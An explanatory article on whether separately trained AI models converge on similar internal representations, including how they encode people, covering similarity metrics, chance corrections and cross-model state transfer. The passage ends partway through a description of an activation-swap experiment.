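# Do AI models converge on the same internal representations, and do they encode people alike?

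## What would it mean for two models to encode a person in the same way?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained AI models to develop similar internal representations of the same things. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes for an input such as a word, a photograph or a name. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about convergence, which is that models converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable.

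Models represent people as lists of numbers. A face-recognition system stores one for every enrolled face, and a language model computes one for a politician's name or a job applicant's CV. If separate models represent people alike, someone who holds data about people in one model's format might be able to read it using another model, and many models might give the same assessment of the same person, though neither necessarily follows. "Alike" can mean at least four things here, and two models can be alike in one sense and very different in another.

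### From an input to a vector

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A photograph enters as the brightness of its pixels. For text, the model replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a list of numbers learned in training. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The result is a new list of numbers, which goes into the next layer.

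A list like this is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A hidden state is the vector that a language model holds at one layer while processing a piece of text. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, each hidden state has 512 entries. An embedding is a representation taken out of the model to store or compare, for instance in a search index.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe how to compare two models. A researcher gives both models the same inputs, chooses a layer in each, and stacks each layer's vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The task is then to measure how similar the two tables are.

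Comparing two models column by column doesn't work, because nothing in the task determines which neuron does what. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if you multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of that matrix, the two changes cancel and the network's output stays exactly the same. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with infinitely many sets of internal coordinates, and the random weights from which training starts help determine which one a model ends up with.

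In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random start. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state into separate features and then rebuilds it, on one copy and applied it to another. The rebuilt states were less accurate than guessing the average state every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second copy as on the first. The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, and nobody has yet repeated the test on models with more than ten billion parameters.

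Rotations can also connect models of different designs. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports that rotations alone brought five language models from four organisations into one common space at the final layer, where matching texts across models succeeded 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Rotations did not work in the middle layers.

### Four people in a plane

Suppose a model represented each person with only two numbers. We could then plot four people as points on a sheet of paper and easily see what can stay the same between models and what can change.

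| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Chloe | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Dev | (4, 1) | (−2, 8) | (4, 3) | (4, 5) |

In model A, Ana and Ben are 1 unit apart, as are Chloe and Dev, and the two pairs are 4 units apart. Model B has the same arrangement, rotated a quarter turn and doubled in size. Almost none of its coordinates match model A's, but every distance is exactly twice as large.

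Model C stretches model A's picture threefold, but only vertically. Ana is now 3 units from Ben, 4 from Chloe and 5 from Dev. Ben is still her nearest neighbour, but Chloe, who was four times as far from Ana as Ben was, is now only a third farther away. Model D stretches the picture fivefold in the same direction. This puts Ben 5 units from Ana, so Chloe, still 4 units away, becomes her nearest neighbour.

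The weakest standard is **same neighbours**. Models A, B and C meet it because Ana and the other three people each have the same nearest neighbour in all three. A stricter standard is **same geometry up to rotation**, which means one picture can be turned, flipped and resized to match the other exactly. Models A and B match in this way, but model C doesn't match them because its picture is stretched in one direction, which these changes can't undo.

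Two models have **interchangeable states** if some fixed map converts one model's vector into a vector the other can use. The standard test is model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe and trace to work by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. If the hybrid performs well, the two representations are compatible at that layer once the map is applied. Models can meet this grade without meeting the geometric one. Dividing the second number by three converts model C's vectors into model A's, and dividing it by five converts model D's. Models A and D could therefore be fully interchangeable even though no person has the same nearest neighbour in both.

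An uneven stretch complicates the exchange between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives how directions carry over between two models connected by a linear map, and the rule for writing a value differs from the rule for reading it. Moving a person up one unit on model A's vertical scale requires adding three units in model C, while reading model A's vertical value from model C requires dividing by three. The two rules are the same under a pure rotation.

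The last grade is **same outputs**. Suppose each model ends in a rule that shortlists some people for a job. If the rule is to shortlist everyone whose first number is above 2, models A and D both pick Chloe and Dev, so they agree on every decision even though their nearest neighbours are entirely different. An exact copy of model A has identical representations to the original, but if its rule is "second number above 0.5", it picks Ben and Dev instead.

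Klabunde and colleagues point out more generally that models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations, and different outputs from similar ones. The only safe inference is that if outputs clearly differ, and the final classification layer cannot account for the difference, the representations must differ at some layer. Agreement on outputs can also mislead when the test cases are easy, because any competent model will get those right.

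### Three ways to score the similarity

Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to check by eye, so researchers use scores, three of which are common.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, as Huh and colleagues define it, is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items. An item doesn't count as its own neighbour. With k = 1, models A and B agree on the nearest neighbour of each of the four people, so their score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Models A and C also score 1, and models A and D score 0.

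With k = 2, though, models A and D score 1. Ana's two nearest neighbours are Ben and Chloe in both models, and their order doesn't affect the score. With k = 3, every pair of models must score 1, because each person has only three possible neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score trivially goes to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. For n items, random neighbour lists would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.33 for four people with k = 1 and 0.67 with k = 2. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 captioned images, where the chance score is just under 0.01. A neighbour score means little without k and n, and studies of only a few people need special care.

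CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, takes in all pairs at once. For each model, shift the points so that their average lies at zero. Then compute the inner product of every two people's vectors (multiply entry by entry and add up), which gives a table of similarities between people. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and it runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues give a short formula for this basic version:

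CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here the rows of X and Y are the two models' centred vectors, one per person, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For models A and C, XᵀX has 16 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 16 and 9, and YᵀX has 16 and 3. All other entries are zero. So CKA is (16² + 3²) / (√(16² + 1²) · √(16² + 9²)) = 265 / 294.3, or 0.90.

The Procrustes map is the rotation (reflections allowed) that best lays one model's vectors over the other's. Klabunde and colleagues write the mismatch that remains as

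min ‖XQ − Y‖

where Q runs over all rotations and reflections. The map does more than supply a score, since anyone who has Q can use it to carry new vectors across. The raw mismatch does depend on position and size, so that models A and B would look far apart merely because one picture is twice as large. The usual remedy is to centre both sets of points and scale them to the same total size first. The mismatch then runs from 0, a perfect fit, to about 1.41.

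| Model A compared with | Neighbour score, k = 1 | Neighbour score, k = 2 | CKA | Procrustes mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (turned and doubled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C (stretched threefold) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Model D (stretched fivefold) | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The neighbour score leaves out all distances and everything beyond the k-th neighbour. This is an advantage if you think comparisons between distant items are noise. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend towards alignment. They defended their switch to neighbours by arguing that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

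CKA and the Procrustes mismatch both detect an uneven stretch, but large distances dominate them, so one outlier can make two models look the same. If we add a fifth person 100 units to the right of Ana, level with the middle of the group, in both model A and model D, the CKA between the models rises from 0.59 to above 0.999. The original four haven't moved, and their nearest neighbours still differ between the models.

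 You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, built a score that sits between these extremes. They keep the neighbour score but give each shared neighbour a weight, which shrinks as the two models disagree about how far away that neighbour is:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, and τ sets the tolerance. For models A and B, every weight is 1. For models A and C, with k = 1, the score drops from 1 to 0.40 at τ = 1, and to almost 0 at τ = 0.01. Real vision and language models behave rather like models A and C. You et al. find robust agreement about which inputs are near each other, but much weaker agreement about distances.

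Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score also ignores uneven stretching, it cannot compare models meaningfully when there are few examples. If each vector has at least as many entries as there are people, an unrestricted linear map can generally turn any arrangement of those people into any other, so the score is the same whatever the models have learned. Four people with 512 numbers each easily meet this condition.

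Fitted rotations carry a milder form of the risk. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so one set of them can be rotated quite well onto another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) guards against this by fitting the rotation on half of its videos, testing it on the other half, and reporting every result alongside that of a random rotation. Raw scores have other faults too. For example, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) mentions that they depend on a model's depth and width.

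### A face, a name and a stranger's CV

A person can enter a model in three very different ways, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

A face template is the embedding of a face that a recognition system stores to identify a person. Engineers train the network to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same face and dissimilar ones for photographs of different faces. The system recognises someone by measuring the distance between a new photograph's embedding and the stored template. The template encodes whatever in a face's appearance helps to tell people apart. Names and biographies are stored separately.

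A language model's representation of a named individual is the hidden state, a vector, that it computes on text such as "Marie Curie". The input is only her name, so anything else the vector contains about her comes from the weights, and therefore from the model's training text. For a private person with a common name, the vector may reflect little more than the name's language, its usual gender, and better-known people who share it. The vector also changes with the layer and the surrounding sentence, so a fair comparison has to hold both fixed.

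Two models could also match in how they encode relations between people. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and fundamental physics, describes evidence that facts such as "Alice is a descendant of Bob" take a cone-like geometric form that recurs across language models. Two models could share that form and still differ on almost everything else about Alice.

The remaining case is a stranger who appears only in the model's input, such as a CV or a chat. The weights hold no facts about this person. The hidden state combines what the text states with what the model infers from patterns in its training data. For example, a graduation year suggests an age, and a hobby or turn of phrase may suggest gender or class. The hidden state disappears once processing ends, unless someone saves it.

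The three cases differ in how surprising agreement would be. Two models given the same CV, or two face systems given the same photograph, have the same evidence, so some similarity will come from the input alone. Even a simple count of shared words would place two nurses' CVs near each other. A bare name provides almost no shared input, so agreement beyond what the name itself suggests must come from training, most likely on overlapping text.

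### Early answers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same pictures, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. They then recorded how strongly each unit responded across a large set of images, and looked for the unit in another network whose responses correlated most strongly with its own.

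Some units had near-perfect counterparts in the other network, but 17 per cent of those in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third and 92 in the fourth, then fell to 75 in the fifth. Part of the mismatch may arise because networks use different numbers of units to capture the same variation. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover human faces with six units and another with five, which would leave one unit without a partner.

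To allow for this, they predicted each unit from a weighted combination of units in the other network. In the first layer, fewer than five units on average were enough for a good prediction. From the third layer up, predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of units. The researchers could not tell whether the features were different or their method was too weak. They concluded that networks share some features and not others, and that groups of units often span the same small subspace even though the individual units differ.

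Later studies reached different conclusions. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) developed a strict theory of when two groups of units span the same subspace, and found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues applied CKA to networks with different random starts. They found that it reliably matched corresponding layers where earlier scores had failed, and that wider networks learn more similar representations. Researchers still disagree about which score to use. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a global trend towards similarity, but say that its extent is not fully known and that apparent convergence depends crucially on the metric.

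## Do models become more alike inside as they become more capable?

Huh and colleagues argue that they do, and that the process has an endpoint. They picture a photograph and its caption as two projections of the same event in the world. A model that gets good enough at predicting either one has to capture the structure of the event itself, so image models and language models should end up in the same place. In the idealised case that they work out mathematically, the photograph and the caption each preserve everything about the event, and the two models agree on how similar every pair of items is. It is hard to make a stronger claim of convergence than that. (Why training might push models together is a question for a later section.)

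Real models fall well short of the ideal, so the evidence is a trend. Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each of 78 vision models could solve. They then used 1,000 photographs of places to measure how alike the models' internal representations were at each level of competence. The models that solved more tasks shared more nearest neighbours with each other than the weak models did.

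Their better-known experiment compares language models with vision models. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Some of the vision models had learned to sort images into categories, and others to fill in missing patches, to recognise different views of one image (DINOv2) or to match images to captions (CLIP). For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, the vision model processed the image and the language model processed only the caption. The neighbour score, with k = 10, then compared the image's nearest neighbours among the images with the caption's nearest neighbours among the captions.

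Language models' scores rose roughly linearly with their ability to predict web text. Better vision models also scored higher. CLIP models scored highest, as expected, because they had learned from captions, and their scores fell after further training to classify images.

The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two models shared on average 1.6 of every ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of every ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They found that more detailed captions raise the score, so part of the gap may exist because a caption leaves out most of what an image shows.

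### Why bigger models score higher by chance

The evidence for the trend comes from comparing the scores of small and large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this comparison is biased towards large models, for two reasons.

One is width, the number of entries in each vector. The top line of the CKA formula adds up the squared entries of YᵀX, a table with one entry for every pairing of a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other. If we divide the table by n − 1, each entry becomes the covariance of two neurons across the n inputs. For two models with nothing in common, every true covariance is zero, but an estimate from a limited number of inputs almost never comes out at exactly zero. If each neuron has variance 1, the expected square of the estimate is 1/(n − 1). The table has d_x × d_y entries, where d_x and d_y are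 the widths of the two models, so the expected total is

d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and two models of width 1,024, pure noise contributes a total of about 1,025, and doubling both widths quadruples it. CKA divides this total by a measure of each model's similarity to itself, which also grows with width, but not fast enough to cancel the effect. For two models of equal width d that output only independent noise, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 at width 256, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. Real layers vary in fewer directions than they have neurons, so their chance scores are lower, but still far from zero.

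The neighbour score has no such problem, because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

Deeper models can also score higher by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated models made of random numbers, the best CKA score was consistently higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

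Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so raw CKA could rise with model size even if larger models were no more alike than smaller ones.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly. They keep the images in order and shuffle the captions, so that each image gets the caption of some other image. This leaves each model's own geometry intact but destroys any real correspondence between the two. They compute the score again, repeat the process a few hundred times, add the real score to the list and sort it. The value 95 per cent of the way up the list is the threshold τ. The corrected score is

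(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the real score, or zero if s does not exceed τ. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. When the score is the best of many layer pairs, they shuffle every layer in the same way and pick the best pair afresh each time, so that the threshold includes the luck of the search.

Suppose we shuffle 19 times. With the real score, this makes 20 values, and the threshold is the 19th from the bottom. If the real score is the highest of all, the threshold is simply the highest shuffled score. Here are some invented results for a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model:

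| | Real score | Highest shuffled score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, small model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CKA, large model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour score, small model | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Neighbour score, large model | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

Raw CKA rises by half, but the rise disappears once we correct for chance. The same correction barely changes the neighbour score, because its chance level was tiny.

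Gröger and colleagues got a similar result when they reran the experiment on 204 pairs of real models, each pairing a vision model with a language model. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The correction cut the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for the neighbour score. Comparisons between video models and language models showed the same pattern.

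All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA as well as on the neighbour measure, so image models and language models share some overall geometry. But the evidence that they share more of it as they improve largely disappeared.

Gröger and colleagues also report that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They propose replacing the Platonic claim with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. Their evidence on distances comes from a version of CKA that gives weight only to items very close together. At its narrowest setting, raw scores were near 1 and corrected scores near 0.

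That looks like a weak test. If the vectors have unit length, as in the original experiment, this setting gives a pair of items at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/0.02). *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour in the Wikipedia set is about 0.8 in DINOv2, which corresponds to a weight of roughly two billionths. For a typical item, then, the score compares little besides the item with itself, so it could hardly detect any agreement on distances.

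### Which neighbours, or how far away?

You et al. tested distances in a better way and also found a flaw in the contrast between local and global measures. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers the whole set of items instead of the nearest few, and it uses the size of each similarity instead of only which items are near each other. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other did not.

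They therefore built a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the least total length. In model A from the four-people example, the tree links Ana to Ben and Chloe to Dev, then joins the two pairs with a link of length 4. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The same 204 pairs all scored above chance after the same shuffling correction, and larger models generally scored higher. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales but differ in distances.

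They then gave each shared neighbour or link the weight described in the previous section, which shrinks as the difference between its lengths in the two models grows. With the tolerance τ at 1, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value and the tree score 83 per cent. At 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 per cent, and at 0.01 both kept less than 6 per cent. We would expect roughly these losses if the two models' distances differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average. More tellingly, the scores also rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance tightened.

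At the strictest tolerance, 90 per cent of model pairs still beat chance on the neighbour score, compared with 40 per cent on the tree score. Shuffling the captions destroys both shared neighbours and shared distances, so a pair of models can pass the test just by having far more neighbours in common than expected by chance, even if their distances don't match.

The tree score mostly measures agreement on nearest neighbours, although it is meant to capture global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In its tests on vision and language models, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. This helps to explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the tree score and the nearest-neighbour score. The remaining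 links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this match improves with model size.

Shi and colleagues also found that the models differ in which items they place farther apart. If two models ranked all distances in the same order and one only stretched the long distances more, their neighbours would match perfectly but their CKA would be lower, which would reconcile the findings. But allowing for any change of scale that preserves the order explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit explained.

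### Could the correction hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues mainly object to the shuffling correction itself. They show that the chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors really vary, which differs between layers. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension. If the highest score before shuffling comes from a different pair of layers, the correction subtracts one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

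Suppose the best layer scores 0.40 in a small model and 0.50 in a large one, and the chance level at that layer is 0.10 in both. Correcting at that layer alone gives 0.33 and 0.44, so the larger model still scores higher. But suppose each model also has a layer with no particular match and a high chance level, 0.20 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one. The correction for the best of all layers uses those higher levels as its thresholds and gives 0.25 and 0.17, so a real increase appears as a decrease.

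Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, shrank or reversed in the families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction never changed the direction of the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

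I would not read more than that into the result, and neither does the group, because OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 each have only three sizes in the test, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The group also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers separately before choosing the best, which should avoid subtracting the wrong chance level. Instead, the trend reversed.

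A version of CKA that subtracts the chance level mathematically should help, because its expected value for unrelated models is zero at every layer. But the two groups got different results when they applied the shuffling correction to this score. In Gröger and colleagues' analysis, the correction reduced the score's correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while in Shi and colleagues' analysis it changed the trends by at most 0.06. This may be partly because Gröger and colleagues ranked all the language models together, while Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

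Even the neighbour trend is sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues trim extreme values from the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ models, at a layer halfway through the network, the neighbour trend went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed. This result covers one model family at one depth, but the reversal came from a preprocessing choice that is unrelated to what the models have learned.

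### Ten neighbours out of a thousand

Most of these results come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of that set, and in so small a set even the closest item may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the neighbour score between DINOv2, a vision model, and an OpenLLaMA language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly enlarged sets. The score for images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours was increased with the set to always cover the nearest 1 per cent.

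Among a million items, more capable language models no longer matched the vision model more closely when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they still did when it used the nearest 1 per cent, or 10,000 items. This suggests that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about fairly broad groups.

Shi and colleagues reply that matching ten neighbours in a larger set is a stricter test, so some of the fall is to be expected. That is right, but in their own measurements the score fell much more for some pairs of models than for others. Each time they doubled the set, the typical score fell by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, and by about a seventh for two vision models. It hardly fell for two copies of a Pythia model with different random starts.

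It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* extends the original comparison to 55 language models. When capability is measured by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge or logical reasoning, the newer models no longer follow the earlier trend, and their similarity to DINOv2 levels off. The trend partly continues on older benchmarks that are closer to plain text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds that the trend persists in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions may have limited the similarity scores of the better models. Outside researchers can run these comparisons only on models whose weights are public, which excludes many of the most capable ones.

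### Molecules, materials and proteins

Images and captions are an awkward test of convergence because a caption omits so much of the image. Scientific models offer a different test. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, some read a molecule written as a string of characters, and a few are ordinary language models.

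Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best performer. Models that take molecules as text strings resembled models that take atomic positions, and their similarity was higher than the highest figure for vision and language models on the same type of score. For proteins, the match between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best match for small molecules.

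One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicts the energies of small molecules accurately but represents them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its solution works for those molecules but does not generalise. On familiar materials, training data also mattered more than design. Models of different designs trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than models of the same design trained on different datasets.

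The result that fits the Platonic reading least well came from testing the models on large, complex molecules very different from anything most of the materials models had trained on. Nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their representations carried almost the same information. They were alike because they all missed the same things. Similarity between two models is therefore not enough to show that either has captured reality.

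Edamadaka and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of each model and did not search for the best match, so their comparisons avoid one of the problems that Gröger and colleagues identified. Width may still have contributed to the small-molecule trend, which was measured on 1,000 molecules with a score that covers all distances.

### What holds for concepts in general

The evidence for shared concepts is strongest among models of the same kind. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) examined 23 base models from six families and found that they share relations both within and between concepts.

 

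Whether models agree on fine detail depends on the items being compared. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that openly available language models agree strongly on the broad layout of their inputs and less on local neighbourhoods, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, however, six language models ranked the distances between images of one category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, partly because they all read the same detailed captions.

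Vision and language models agree well on categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* averages all the images in each category and compares the distances between those averages. The rank correlation between the two models' distances is 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. On the full ordering of individual images, vision and language models reach only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Longer captions help only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain the gap. Within a single category, vision and language models reach 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between two vision models, which suggests that they share some finer structure too.

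A stronger claim may still hold for part of what a model represents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines only the directions in a model's hidden states that affect the words it might produce, and argues that within that space the representations of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. The next section covers whether such a rotation lets one model use another's states.

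Models that represent categories alike don't necessarily represent individual people alike. All people belong to one category, so two models can separate people from dogs and cars in exactly the same way and still differ in which people they represent as similar.

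## Can one model use another model's internal states?

Similarity scores compare two models' vectors without testing whether either model can use the other's. A harder test is to take a hidden state from one model (the donor), convert it to the format of another (the recipient), substitute it for one of the recipient's own states and let the recipient finish its computation. If the output changes as expected from the donor's state, the recipient's later layers can use the converted state.

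Two models can score high on similarity even when one can't use the other's internal states. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, a larger model from the same family. The converted states pointed in almost the same direction as Pythia-410M's own, with an average cosine of 0.97. But replacing Pythia-410M's states with the converted ones at one layer cut the share of its replies that contained the right answer from 8.8 to 0.3 per cent. Putting its own states back by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. The converted vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length only raised the share to 0.8 per cent.

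A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector. Hidden states can also share a large component that has little to do with their content. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that one early token could push the cosine between almost any two words to about 1. A map that reproduces only this shared component would have a high cosine but lose whatever distinguishes one input from another.

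Cárdenas Piepereit also trained small networks to convert a donor model's states into a recipient's, using three pairs of language models. For each pair, the converted state was closer to the correct state than to any of 19 others in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent by chance. But inserting the converted state into the recipient steered the generated text towards the donor's question in 23 per cent of trials for one pair and in none for the other two. With only 30 trials per pair, the 23 per cent is a rough figure.

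### Earlier ways of joining networks

The idea of converting one model's vectors for use in another predates today's language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* traces it to work on translation. Mikolov and colleagues used a linear map to link the word embeddings of different languages, and Xing and colleagues then restricted the map to a rotation. Model stitching did something similar for the layers of image networks. Researchers have since fitted such maps between face-recognition models and between stored embeddings, which later sections cover.

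*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require fitting a map between models. You choose a set of anchor items and describe every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor. Rotating or resizing a model's space doesn't change these similarities, so two models that differ only in those ways give every item the same description. A classifier trained on one model's descriptions can then work on the other's.

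Other researchers train the link between the models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to merge one language model's cache (the intermediate results it keeps about the text so far) into another's. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent higher than for the individual models and about 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models exchanged text. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that passing hidden states works slightly better than passing caches. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model passed its internal states to a 4-billion-parameter one, the score on a set of mathematics problems was 88 with hidden states and 86 with caches.

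These links are useful, but a trained network can learn to compensate for many of the differences between models. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the models were alike to begin with than the success of a rotation, which can compensate for much less.

### Putting France in place of Germany

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use each other's internal states when these are converted with only a rotation and one change of scale. The test relies on how language models recall facts. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model's early and middle layers build a vector at the word "Germany", which later layers use as a key to look up "Berlin" in the model's weights.

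The Stanford researchers take the donor's hidden state at "France", convert it, and put it in place of the recipient's state at "Germany". The rest of the prompt stays the same. If the recipient now answers "Paris", the transfer has worked. The donor's state only has to indicate which country the question is about, because the recipient can retrieve the capital from its own weights.

The conversion is

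ẑ_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's key and μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys. We subtract the donor's average, rotate by R, rescale by s and add the recipient's average. To find R, put the centred keys for the same facts into the columns of two tables, Z_A and Z_B, and factorise their product:

Z_B Z_Aᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ, s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖

U and V only rotate and reflect, while Σ stretches. Leaving out Σ gives the Procrustes map, and s scales the donor's keys so that their overall spread matches that of the recipient's keys.

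For example, Dev from the first section is at (4, 1) in model A, where the four people's average is (2, 0.5). Subtracting the average gives (2, 0.5), a quarter turn gives (−0.5, 2) and doubling gives (−1, 4). Adding model B's average, (−1, 4), gives (−2, 8), Dev's exact position in model B. Converting between models A and C is only approximate, because one scale factor can't reproduce an uneven stretch. It puts Dev at about (4.4, 2.1) instead of (4, 3), which is still closer to his own position in model C than to anyone else's. An approximate conversion may be good enough if later layers only need to identify which item a key refers to.

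Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair kept only the facts that both models recalled unaided. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these, used a second set to choose the layers for the swap, and measured success on subjects that appeared in neither set.

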